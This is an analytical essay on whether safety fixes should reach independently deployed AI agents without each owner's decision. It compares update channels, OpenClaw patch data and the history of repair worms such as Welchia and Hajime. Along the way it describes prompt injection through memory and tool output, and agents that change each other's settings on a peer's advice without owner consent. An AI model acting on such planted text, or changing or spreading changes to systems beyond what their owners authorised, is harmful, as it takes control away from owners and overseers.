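# Should safety fixes spread automatically between independently deployed AI agents?

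## What is being asked: fixes, channels and owners

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses tools, accounts or files to act on someone's behalf. It might answer a person's email, or find and fix faults in a company's code. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent plans its way through multi-step tasks "with little to no human oversight".

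A safety fix is a change meant to remove a security flaw or a harmful behaviour from an agent. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. Many agents are independently deployed, meaning that they have different owners, none of whom has authority over the others' agents. Each owner has to hear of a fix, decide on it and install it, so a known flaw can remain in thousands of agents long after a fix exists. The question is whether a fix should ever reach these agents without each owner's decision, either pushed from a centre or passed from agent to agent.

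Whether fixes should spread automatically depends heavily on the channel, meaning the route by which a fix reaches an agent and whoever controls that route. The definition includes the controller because a route that carries fixes will also carry anything else its controller later sends.

### The parts of an agent

Engineers usually divide an agent into the model and everything around it, which they call the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as "Agent = Model + Harness", and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the harness to the rest of the vehicle. A language model on its own takes in text, produces one response and stops. The harness runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action.

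A fix can change four parts of an agent: the model, the program that runs it, the add-on tools, and the stored instructions and memory. The last three make up the harness.

A fix to the model replaces it with a different version, either newly trained or older. This can remove unwanted behaviour that no patch to the surrounding code would fix, but it may also change other behaviour unintentionally.

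The program is ordinary code. Among other things, it determines which actions the agent may take on its own, which need the user's approval, and which it may never take. A fix to the program can therefore block an action regardless of what the model outputs.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) describes tools as letting an agent edit files, query databases or control devices. A fix can repair a faulty tool or disconnect it, and changing one default can disconnect a whole class of tools. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, changed a default in its desktop app so that extensions load only if someone explicitly enables them.

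Stored instructions define the agent's role and limits, and memory keeps facts between sessions. Both are mostly text, so they are the easiest part to change but the least dependable place for a fix. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes persistent instructions as context that the model sees, "not an enforced permission rule". Adding an instruction that forbids an action makes the action less likely, but only a control outside the model can rule it out.

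The same weakness makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), tool output typically returns to the model with no explicit mark of how far to trust it. Planted text that reaches the agent's memory can survive a patch, because the patch replaces code but leaves memory unchanged.

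### Who controls each part

When an owner rents the model, it stays on the provider's servers and the agent reaches it over the internet, so the provider can change or withdraw it without touching the owner's machine. In *Deprecations*, its public list of models being retired, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. On 11 June 2026, for example, it told developers that it would remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its programming interface on 11 December. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for "safety or compliance concerns".

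An owner who wants to run a model on their own machine can download an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produced) are public. The developer no longer controls that copy. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

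Copies of an open-weight model also come to differ as people retrain, compress and merge them, so the developer faces what *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls "a distribution of possible downstream model variants". A fix that works on the original may have no effect on an altered copy, or may break it.

When an agent's owner rents the model, either the owner or a provider may control the other parts. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, uses a rented model, but the program is on the owner's computer. OpenClaw, an agent program that owners install themselves and can message through chat services such as Discord, is also on the owner's computer. Stored instructions are usually there too, but a provider can hold them. OpenAI stored reusable prompts for developers on its own platform, then scheduled that service to shut down on 30 November 2026 and asked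 developers to move the text into their own code.

Tools often come from yet another party. According to OpenClaw's *Updating* guide, the main program can update successfully even when an add-on fails to update, in which case the updater keeps the old add-on where it can. The updater also doesn't change any local copy of an add-on that the owner has chosen to load. An owner with a rented model, a downloaded program and a dozen add-ons therefore depends on many suppliers, each of whom can repair only one part of the agent.

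### Five ways a fix can arrive

Four questions separate the ways of delivering a fix. Who decides that a given agent will get it? Who carries it there? Can the owner refuse? Can anyone stop it and undo it? In order of decreasing owner control, the answers run as follows:

| Way of delivery | Who decides | Who carries the fix | Can the owner refuse? | Can anyone stop and undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
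| Notice only | The owner, each time | The owner, from the supplier's release | Yes, by doing nothing | The owner can, within technical limits |
| Automatic update | The owner, in advance, through a setting; the supplier picks content and timing | The supplier | Yes, by changing the setting | The supplier can halt it; the owner can often go back |
| Forced update | The vendor or platform | The vendor or platform | No, short of giving up the product | Only the vendor or platform |
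| Outside repair | Someone who is neither owner nor supplier | That outsider | Rarely, since the owner may not know of it | The outsider can stop; undoing it usually falls to the owner |
| Self-spreading fix | Whoever released it, once, for every system it can reach | Each repaired system | Only by shutting it out beforehand | Nobody reliably can, once copies act on their own |

OpenClaw's auto-updater is "off by default", according to its *Automatic updates* page, and the program only logs a hint at startup when a newer version exists. Hermes Agent, a similar program from Nous Research, also shows passive notices, which the owner can silence. Installing a fix then depends on the owner reading the notice, and the obvious worry is that OpenClaw agents will go unpatched.

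An automatic update installs a fix without asking the owner each time, under a setting the owner can change. Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default in Claude Code's standard installer. The program checks for updates at startup and while it runs, installs them in the background and uses the new version the next time it starts. An owner can turn this off, or choose a release track that lags by about a week and skips versions with major faults. The four answers are the same for an OpenClaw owner who has turned on automatic updates, but that owner had to choose them, whereas a Claude Code owner may never have thought about them.

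An owner who has chosen automatic updates can still find one inconvenient. OpenClaw waits for running work to finish and then counts down one minute before updating, but after 15 minutes it updates even if work is still running. An administrator can postpone the update once, by an hour. The restart permanently closes any open terminal sessions.

A forced update is one that the vendor or platform installs and the owner cannot refuse. It makes sense to count a lockout, in which the agent won't work until it is updated, as forced too. The owner may install the update, but the only alternative is to stop using the agent. In *Claude needs to update and doesn't work when I do*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user typed the update command after Claude Code displayed a message that a newer version "is required to continue".

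An outside repair is made by someone with no prior relationship to the computer's owner, unlike a vendor, which supplied the software and can point to its terms of service. Typically, a police force takes over a botnet (a group of hijacked computers under one remote controller) and uses its controls to clean the machines.

With a self-spreading fix, each repaired system passes the fix on to others. The model is the repair worm. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without a person's help, and a few programmers have written worms to close security holes. The person who releases a repair worm decides once, and the worm then spreads without anyone examining the systems that receive it.

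A fix is easier to stop when it goes out slowly. In a staged rollout, the supplier sends an update to a small share of systems first and stops if they fail. Spreading installations over time is a weaker safeguard, since it helps only if somebody notices trouble in the first few and stops the rest. For example, the sample configuration in an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Updating* guide sets a six-hour wait, then spreads installations over the next twelve hours.

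A rollback is meant to return a system to its state before an update, but it can be incomplete. OpenClaw warns that reinstalling the old program "cannot undo migrated state", so the old version may be unable to read stored data that the new version has converted. Nous Research has Hermes Agent save selected files before each update, but its automatic quick snapshots skip any file larger than 1 GiB. A rollback also cannot recall emails that the agent sent after the update.

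### Three hard cases

When a provider replaces a rented model overnight, how to classify the update depends on whether the owner had another option at the time, not on how fast the change happened. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest", for example, always points to a recent model from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved the name to a new version on 24 June 2026, and OpenAI moved it again on 7 October. An agent that asks for "chat-latest" gets a different model the next morning, though nothing on the owner's machine has changed. This update is automatic because the owner chose a name that moves between versions and could have chosen a fixed version instead. (OpenAI recommends other models for production use.) Once OpenAI retires the fixed version too, the owner can no longer refuse, and the change becomes a forced update with notice. The reversal of GPT-4o was also forced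 for anyone who had no way to keep the faulty version.

When a company updates its own thousand agents, the owner is making the decision, because the company runs the agents and answers for them. For example, Anthropic lets an organisation using Claude Code set a minimum version that its users cannot override, and prevent the program from starting outside a permitted range of versions. The organisation has chosen these updates, even though they look exactly like forced updates to an employee. It can also refuse Anthropic's updates by blocking every update path and distributing versions it chooses.

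The company's update therefore falls outside the question. Its agents are numerous but not independently deployed, and no one has overridden an owner's decision. The company may still handle the update badly, and a staged rollout would be wise, but that is an engineering matter within one organisation. The question would apply if the company managed agents for a thousand clients, each responsible for their own agents. Those clients would be owners, and the company would need authority from each of them.

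Advice is the most awkward case to classify. One agent might tell another that a setting is dangerous, and the other might then switch it off. No one has pushed any code, and the receiving agent agreed to the change, but its agreement is not its owner's consent. The right label depends on what the owner authorised. If the owner told the agent to accept such advice from that source, the change is an automatic update delivered in an unusual way. If the agent only passes the advice to its owner, who then decides, it is notice only. If the owner authorised nothing and the adviser has no tie to the supplier, it is an outside repair. That repair becomes a self-spreading fix, consisting only of text, if the receiving agent goes on to advise others in the same way.

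Advice also poses a technical problem. To an agent, a helpful message telling it to change its settings can look identical to a prompt injection, so the authority to make the change has to come from something other than the message. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* leaves open when an agent should trust instructions from a peer, as opposed to an agent that coordinates its work. OpenClaw has a strict rule for one narrow case, when someone asks the agent by chat to update itself. That person must be on the owner's list or have a verified link to a current administrator, because "being allowed to chat does not grant owner permissions".

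### Three tests

Three tests apply to any channel that bypasses the owner's decision. The consent test is whether the owner, or someone authorized to decide for the owner, agreed to the change. The collateral damage test is how much harm the fix does to systems or people. The hijacking test is how likely someone else is to gain control of the channel, and what they could then send through it.

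## The argument for not waiting for the owner

The case for bypassing owners is strongest when it rests on other people's safety, since an owner who risks only their own files can reasonably ask to be left alone. It has four premises:

1. An unrepaired agent endangers people other than its owner.
2. Many owners install fixes late or never.
3. Attacks now arrive faster than owners act.
4. An automatic fix would do less harm than the delay.

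An automatic fix here means any fix that arrives without a new decision by the owner, even if the owner could have refused it. If all four premises are true, waiting for each owner leaves other people exposed to a danger that someone could have removed with a smaller sacrifice.

### Danger to other people

According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, an attacker who takes over a copy of OpenClaw gets everything the agent can access, which may include service passwords, logged-in browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker can also send messages in the owner's name over WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. The owner's friends and customers, who can't control whether the owner updates, have little reason to distrust those messages. Techzine also links exposed copies to organisations in health care, finance and government, where an agent's passwords might give the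 attacker access to other people's records.

Attackers can also use a hijacked machine against strangers. The security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for OpenClaw copies and warned in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that attackers could use the machines as a base for other operations. Attackers have used botnets of ordinary computers this way for decades.

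One objection is that most of these losses fall on the owner, and that access isn't yet harm. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, published on 4 February 2026, reported no confirmed widespread exploitation at the time. SecurityWeek's later article, *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts*, reported that attackers were still exploiting old versions, but gave no count of victims, whether owners or others. SecurityScorecard matched 549 exposed copies to earlier breach activity, but such a match doesn't prove that anyone hijacked the agent.

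The danger to others is real, but nobody has measured its size, and it varies widely between agents. An agent that holds client records and sends email can hurt many people. The case for overriding the owner is weak for an agent that only sorts its owner's photographs on a disconnected laptop, because it can hurt almost nobody.

### Late and missing repairs

OpenClaw's developers released version 2026.1.29 on 29 January 2026. It fixed a flaw that let an attacker take full control of an agent if the owner clicked a malicious link. SecurityWeek dates the public disclosure to 1 February and the University of Toronto dates it to 3 February, so owners had three to five days to update before the flaw became public.

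Many owners didn't install the fix. By 9 February SecurityScorecard had found 40,214 copies exposed to the internet, and attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 of them. That is about a third, close to SecurityScorecard's own figure of 35.4%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 63% for the same scan, and Techzine wrote that most copies were running versions older than the fix. These figures are hard to reconcile, but a cautious reading is that somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the exposed copies still lacked the fix up to eleven days after its release.

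Another scan supports the same conclusion. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* sorted 17,470 copies by the product name on their control page and found that only 8.8% displayed "OpenClaw". The rest displayed "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot", which SecurityWeek explains are earlier names of the same program, although the analysis treats them as competing variants. More than nine in ten of these copies therefore probably predated the last name change, though a name is only a rough guide to a version.

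None of this measures how quickly owners patched. A scan counts copies at one moment and doesn't follow the same copies over time, and a fast-growing program gains new copies every day. SecurityScorecard's count rose from 24,034 to 40,214 during its investigation, but the company changed its search method in between, so the rise can't be attributed to growth alone. The percentages circulating online for how many owners patched within days or weeks can't be traced to a measurement.

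The number of repairs makes it easy to understand why owners install them late. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security advisories that OpenClaw's developers published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. One release can settle many advisories, but an owner who kept OpenClaw's default of manual updates would need to update very often. Even an owner who promptly installed the repair of 29 January could have remained vulnerable until they updated again. According to SecurityWeek, researchers soon found that this repair was incomplete, and the developers closed the remaining hole in version 2026.1.30.

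The scans have an important bias because they detect only copies on the open internet, whose owners may be unusually careless. But OpenClaw listened on every network connection by default, according to Techzine, so an owner could be exposed just by accepting the standard settings. The one-click attack also worked on copies that accepted connections only from their own machine, according to the University of Toronto, so an unknown number of vulnerable copies never appeared in any scan.

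A better objection is that a late owner may never have noticed the fix, rather than considered it and refused. If most late owners never noticed, the supplier could repair most of their agents by turning automatic updates on by default, and anyone who objected could turn them off again. The OpenClaw figures are good evidence for changing the default, but they are little evidence of how many owners would still refuse, and those are the only owners a forced update would override.

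### Attacks within hours

Developers used to gain time by repairing a flaw privately, warning the main users and publishing the details later. They assumed that attackers needed those details. Madhavapeddy (2026) argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that AI has undermined this assumption, because an AI agent needs only a rough idea of where to look.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who maintains open-source software, reached this view while repairing a web library in August 2026. Within about ten minutes of his posting the proposed fix for public review, his website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. His AI agent had already produced a working attack in under a minute. He also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent using the older model GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their official descriptions and 7% without them. In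 2026, the first attack on the programming tool marimo came nine hours after the advisory, and the first on Langflow, which people use to build AI systems, came after 20 hours.

The most striking number in Madhavapeddy's note is an average time to exploit of minus seven days, down from about 63 days in 2018–19. It means that, on average, attackers strike a week before the patch appears. This proves that attackers are fast, but it partly undercuts the case for pushing fixes, since nobody can deliver a fix that doesn't exist yet. Faster delivery helps only against the attacks that come afterwards. (These may still be most of them, as an average date for first attacks doesn't reveal how many follow.)

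In June 2026 researchers also built an AI-driven worm in a laboratory, to which sceptics replied that its targets were deliberately weak.

The emergency repair of PHP in October 2026 is a much larger test. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and the two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had been in it for more than a decade. Auditors reported bugs there in 2024, but *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) says these went unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) recounts how the security firm Calif found a way to exploit them in early August 2026 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, one of the 2024 auditors counts three teams that independently built attacks within six weeks, and concludes that the code had stayed the same but had become easier to examine.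 Tolmo sells AI security tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support it.

A small group then prepared the fix in secret for about ten weeks and got it to the biggest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. But the flaws' reference numbers appeared on forums the day before the release, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Amazon had already seen an attempted attack on 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) adds that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out.

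Almost all of that activity consisted of attempts. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a Dutch monitoring laboratory had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries by 26 October. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers set up to favour the attacker. But there was no known public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, withdrew a statement that had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

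Later coverage was still divided. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The detailed reports from late October support the calmer view, at least for the first week.

Whittaker gives two reasons why the expected wave of attacks didn't come: the early deliveries to large hosts worked, and the flaws happened to be hard to exploit. That luck may not last, because a great many servers remain unpatched. SC Media UK also reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has an unreleased attack that its chief executive says works against ordinary server configurations.

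Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on handling security flaws, doubts that the episode was new. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), she compares it to the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system in 2008, only "with AI sprinkles on top", but she expects many more such cases as AI tools audit the same old code. That seems right, and it suggests a narrower version of the third premise: attempts now arrive before most owners act, but successful mass attacks still depend on how difficult the flaw is to exploit and who has already patched.

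### Harm from the fix

The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. For an exposed OpenClaw agent, updating looks clearly less harmful than waiting, because an update forces a restart and ends some terminal sessions, whereas a hijacking can expose every password the agent holds. Some suppliers already work on this basis. Madhavapeddy notes that Google builds very small, frequent updates into its software so that fixes reach users quickly, and some laws now require automatic updates for certain products.

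PHP is a harder case. According to Pearlman, the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. If someone had been able to force it onto every PHP server at once and it had broken one site in a hundred, the damage would have been enormous, because PHP runs 70% of websites. Judging by the public record as of 26 October, it would have exceeded the damage from delay in those first days. Nobody could have known this on 21 October, and the delay isn't over for servers that remain unpatched. But the example shows that an alarming flaw doesn't by itself settle the comparison, which also depends on how likely attack and breakage are and how many systems receive the fix at the same time.

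Owners also have options between patching immediately and doing nothing. Tsai quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which advised owners during the PHP emergency to consider taking affected services offline until they could patch. Taking a site down for an afternoon does harm too, but the owner knows what the harm is and can end it.

The best objection to the premise is that attackers may hijack the channel that delivers the fixes. The University of Toronto urged people to install the new version of OpenClaw, but the same notice recommended disabling automatic downloads from NPM, a public library of software packages. Attackers had taken over NPM accounts in late 2025 and inserted malicious code into several packages. The university wanted someone to review each package before applying it. The two recommendations are consistent, but the second means that an owner who refuses automatic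 updates may be protecting other people as well as themselves.

The premise is therefore plausible for a small, tested fix to a flaw under active attack, and doubtful for a large, rushed one. A calculation could make the comparison more exact, but it would need estimates of breakage for AI agents, which nobody has published.

### Proposals for an immune system

A few people have gone beyond faster updates and proposed that networks repair themselves. In *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*, Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) observe that the internet has no built-in defence comparable to an animal's immune system. So they propose "antibotties", a name that combines "antibody" and "botnet".

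Every computer in a neighbourhood would scan nearby friendly machines for signs of malware. If it found any, it could cut the infected machine off from the network, or break into it before a botnet did and patch it. Other neighbours might carry or filter the machine's traffic in the meantime. If no patch existed, as with an old household device its maker no longer supports, the neighbours could disconnect the machine. Defenders would be faster than a botnet because each checks only its surroundings, while a botnet has to search huge ranges of addresses.

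This would be outside repair, and it would become a self-spreading fix if each repaired machine then repaired its neighbours. Madhavapeddy and colleagues call the idea a thought experiment and warn that a defending machine can't easily tell a pacemaker from a smart light bulb. They also warn that attackers might exploit the repair mechanism or learn new attacks from the alerts that defenders exchange. They suggest a hierarchy of controllers to coordinate the defenders and sealed alerts that only trusted machines can read, but they don't work out who would run the controllers.

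Madhavapeddy proposed a more urgent version on 8 April 2026 in a note titled *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*. Anthropic had just presented Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws and combine several of them into one attack. Hundreds of millions of devices would never receive a fix. Madhavapeddy could see no practical short-term defence except having advanced AI models write "beneficial attacks to inoculate older devices via remote exploits", which local defenders would apply to nearby machines within seconds.

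Another, milder idea in the note is to generate many slightly different versions of the same software so that one attack can't work against all of them. This needs no access to anyone else's machine. The note also mentions Vigilante, a Microsoft research system in which computers pass on security alerts quickly enough to stay ahead of a worm. Passing on a warning is a much smaller step than breaking in, as a reader's anecdote at the end of the note illustrates. The maintainer of a widely used program wanted to patch millions of vulnerable devices and was able to, but a lawyer advised that it would be illegal.

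Both texts are mainly about routers, household gadgets and other neglected devices, with AI as both attacker and repairer. The idea is weaker for AI agents in one respect, because a neglected router often has no supplier still issuing fixes, whereas OpenClaw's developers had a fix ready before the flaw became public. The fix still had to be installed on the OpenClaw copies, but the supplier's own updater could do that without anyone breaking in. The closest match to a neglected router is an abandoned agent, which still runs and holds passwords but whose owner has stopped paying attention.

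### Faster repair by several routes

On the same day as Madhavapeddy's note, the writer Robin Sloan responded to the same worry about AI hackers with nearly the opposite remedy. In *The Galactica option*, Sloan (2026) suggests taking things offline, from home refrigerators to electricity substations, because most of them never needed to be connected. Sloan admits that isolation isn't foolproof, since someone can still carry an infected USB stick inside. A person who accepts that unrepaired systems endanger others, that owners are slow and that attackers are fast could consistently choose either remedy.

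Other remedies fit those three claims equally well. The PHP group gave the fix early to the companies that run the most servers, and each company decided for itself to install it. That worked because a few hosts cover much of the web. Giving an OpenClaw fix to Alibaba early might have repaired very little, even though 45% of the exposed copies ran on its cloud service, according to Techzine. A company that rents out a bare machine doesn't normally maintain the programs its customers install on it.

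SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Adversa AI released SecureClaw, a free tool that runs 55 checks on an OpenClaw installation. It is useful to owners who are willing to act but don't know what to do, but not to owners who never hear of it. Automatic updates by default would reach many in the second group, and a forced update would also reach owners who object.

The main bottleneck may be the time of the people who check reports and prepare releases, rather than delivery. Madhavapeddy cites a paper in which Pesoli and colleagues argue that this time is now the scarce resource. If they are right, some of the effort that might go into pushing fixes to owners would do more good helping maintainers finish those fixes.

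The first three premises therefore support shortening the time a flaw stays open, by whatever means. Only the fourth can justify bypassing the owner, and it has to be argued separately for each channel. The same fix might be a reasonable risk as an automatic update that the supplier can halt, but an unreasonable one when a neighbour's machine breaks in to install it.

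## Self-spreading fixes: worms written to repair

Programmers have been writing programs that track down other programs across networks for half a century, so the harm from self-spreading fixes is partly documented. That record needs careful reading, because some of the best-known repair worms may never have spread beyond a mailing list, and the most famous one may not have been meant as a repair.

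### From Reaper to Code Red

In 1971 Bob Thomas, of the research company BBN, wrote Creeper to show that a program could move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson altered Creeper so that it sometimes copied itself, then wrote Reaper to find the copies and stop them. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson recalls that Creeper caused no unintended problems and could have visited at most 28 machines. The machines' operators were collaborators who had given permission for the underlying software, which existed to move programs between machines.

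Reaper therefore cleaned up machines with permission, and it closed no security flaw. Tomlinson also had a short list of machines, so the program could detect when it had visited them all. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper might remove today's viruses, Tomlinson briefly considered the idea and judged it impractical.

Such programs sometimes got out of control even when they had permission to run. In 1982 two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory made a program that spread to idle workstations and shared out calculations among them. Copies left running overnight often became corrupted and crashed machines across the network, and the researchers stopped the experiments, according to *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* by Vesselin Bontchev, who studied viruses at the University of Hamburg. The paper also describes several "anti-virus" viruses for personal computers,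 which users regarded as just another infection. One of them, Den_Zuko, removed an older virus called Brain and put itself in Brain's place.

Repair worms attracted wide attention in 2001. That summer the Code Red worm infected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft web servers, and several people wrote programs to counter it. LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching* recounts that the code for Code Green, which was meant to fix infected servers, appeared on the Bugtraq security mailing list on 1 September. Its author left readers to assemble it and refused responsibility for any damage. Markus Kern posted CRclean to the same list, but deliberately broke the code first.

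Later lists of "good worms" often include Code Green alongside programs that actually spread. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) is more careful and classes it as written rather than released. There is little record of releases in 2001. *Security Experts Decry Good Worm* (Fisher, 2003) reports that someone released Code Blue to protect servers from Code Red, and that the Cheese worm had earlier tried to repair Linux systems infected by the Li0n worm. Code Blue is a doubtful example, because it also flooded the website of a Chinese security company. None of these accounts gives the number of machines repaired, so the events of 2001 are better evidence that people were interested in the idea than that it worked.

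### Welchia

Microsoft published a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 16 July 2003. On 11 August a worm called Blaster began using the flaw and infected more than 100,000 computers within a week. A second worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), appeared on 18 August. It deleted Blaster from the computers it reached, downloaded Microsoft's patch, tried to install it and restarted the machine. Its author had set it to delete itself in 2004. By late September it had reached hundreds of thousands of computers, according to Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003).

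The first harm came from the traffic Welchia generated. In *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec said that the worm was swamping company networks, cutting some users off from critical systems and stopping administrators from cleaning up Blaster. Weaver and Ellis blame a fault in how Welchia searched for more computers. Blaster searched slowly and produced ordinary traffic, so they judge Welchia far more disruptive to networks than Blaster.

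Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* gives a different cause: too many computers on one network downloading the patch at once. Both could have contributed, but the search alone was enough to cause trouble. *The Welchia Worm* (Bransfield, 2003) describes how one infected laptop overloaded a government organisation's firewall one evening, when most staff had gone home.

The worst documented disruption was on the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which the contractor EDS ran for the US Navy. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web services came almost to a standstill on 50,000 PCs, on a network with 96,815 users. Other estimates are higher. *Navy command engages info warfare campaign* reported that about two-thirds of the computers were disrupted, and Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, passed on a report that three-quarters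 of the network was unusable. Weaver thought this should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

"Unusable" may be too strong. According to Nextgov's *Virus hits Navy Marine Corps Intranet* (2003), the contractor said the network never fully crashed and programs on people's own desktops still worked. The Navy said only the unclassified part was affected. Even so, tens of thousands of people had trouble with email, the web and shared files, and Route Fifty reports that the worm broke out on a Monday and the Navy didn't contain it until Wednesday morning.

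Blaster never got into this network because the Navy had updated its antivirus software in time. Welchia was new, so the software didn't detect it. This weakens a common defence of repair worms. As a reader put it to the security writer Bruce Schneier in 2008, a repair worm reaches only machines that a hostile worm using the same flaw would have infected anyway. The Navy's computers did have the flaw, and a different hostile worm might have got in later, but Welchia, which carried a patch, was the only worm that actually disrupted them.

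The Navy had delayed installing Microsoft's patch to test it, because earlier patches had caused problems, and was about to install it when Welchia struck. "We were erring on the side of caution," Captain Chris Christopher told Route Fifty, adding that he would have hurried if he had known what was coming. The episode supports the complaint that owners patch too slowly, but it also shows that slow owners aren't always careless.

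The Navy ended the outbreak through central control of its network. French (2003), in *Navy investigates NMCI's Welchia outbreak*, quotes an official who credited the network's ability to push software to every workstation. Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) reports that the push restarted each PC automatically and that the help desk warned users they might lose unsaved work. But the Navy knew which machines it was changing, could warn the people using them, and was responsible for the result.

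In September the State Department found Welchia on its unclassified network and disconnected its embassies and consulates for nine hours, during which consular staff couldn't run background checks on visa applicants. A spokesman said there was no reason to believe the worm had damaged the system. IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* quotes a colleague of his who said the department's own precautions were the only cause of the interruption.

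Shutdowns of this kind are a foreseeable result of any uninvited repair, even though a defender of Welchia could blame the department for this one. Staff who find an unknown program spreading through a government network can't simply trust that it was written to help.

Bransfield's account shows the same harm on a smaller scale. The government organisation lost about four hours of work at one site and ten at another. Technicians shut down the first site's computers, copied clean-up tools onto CDs and ran them on every machine, whether or not it showed signs of infection.

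The repair was also unreliable. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia installed the patch improperly, which could leave a computer vulnerable and interfere with a proper installation later. The patch also didn't appear in the computer's list of installed software. Welchia exploited two flaws but tried to repair only one. Microsoft soon replaced the patch with one that covered further faults, but the copies of Welchia already in circulation kept fetching the old one.

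Bransfield attributes the failed installations to Welchia not checking properly for an earlier update that the patch required. The owner of the infected laptop had made the same mistake by hand, because the government website that supplied the patch didn't mention the requirement. The website's operators added the missing information when they learned of the omission, but nobody could correct Welchia once it had been released.

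Symantec found that Welchia also weakened security by installing a file-transfer server on every machine it infected (Bekker, 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*). Bransfield adds that infected computers stayed open to further instructions. A computer could therefore be free of Blaster and have a working patch, but still be less secure than one whose owner had installed the patch normally.

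Because of this opening, Weaver and Ellis doubt that Welchia was meant to help. They point out that attackers routinely close the hole they came through to keep rivals from taking over the same computer, so the patch may have served to protect the author's control of the machines. An attacker would also have had good reason to remove Blaster, because it made computers unstable.

Bekker and Bransfield see the worm as a misguided attempt to do good. It was set to delete itself on a certain date, which fits their view better than the idea that its creator wanted to keep control of the machines. The motive remains uncertain, but it made little difference to the machines' owners, who couldn't have established it in August 2003 and had to treat the worm as hostile either way.

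Welchia also failed to eliminate Blaster. A year later, researchers monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses still saw Blaster scanning for computers to infect from roughly 90,000 small networks. Blaster might have done more damage without Welchia, but some owners cannot be reached by any method. Microsoft's own removal tool also made little difference to the traffic the researchers recorded, even though the company said the tool had cleaned eight million computers in January 2004.

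### Household devices

The next well-known programs of this kind targeted home routers, cameras and video recorders, whose owners seldom update them. Madhavapeddy and colleagues later imagined their "antibotties" for these same devices.

The security company Symantec described Linux.Wifatch in October 2015, when it had reached tens of thousands of devices. Wifatch removed other malicious software, closed a remote-login service that attackers used and left a message asking the owner to change the password and update the device. Symantec watched it for months and saw no hostile acts. The group that wrote it, which called itself the White Team, later published the code. The group had also kept a way to send commands to the devices, using a digital signature to prevent others from doing the same.

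Hajime appeared in October 2016, shortly after Mirai, a botnet of similar devices, became notorious for attacks on websites. Hajime blocked several of the routes Mirai used and displayed a message in which its author claimed to be "just a white hat", meaning a well-intentioned hacker. The security company Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 infected devices in April 2017 and found no code for launching attacks. But the protection lasted only until the device restarted. The author, whose identity outsiders didn't know, could also send new code to the whole network.

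Wifatch and Hajime are the strongest examples in favor of repair worms. Neither caused a known outage like the Navy's, and both probably kept malicious attackers out of some devices for a while. But each also gave a stranger remote control of a large number of other people's devices. If either worm's author had decided to misuse that access, sold it or lost the signing key, the devices would have been part of a botnet, and their owners would have had no way of knowing.

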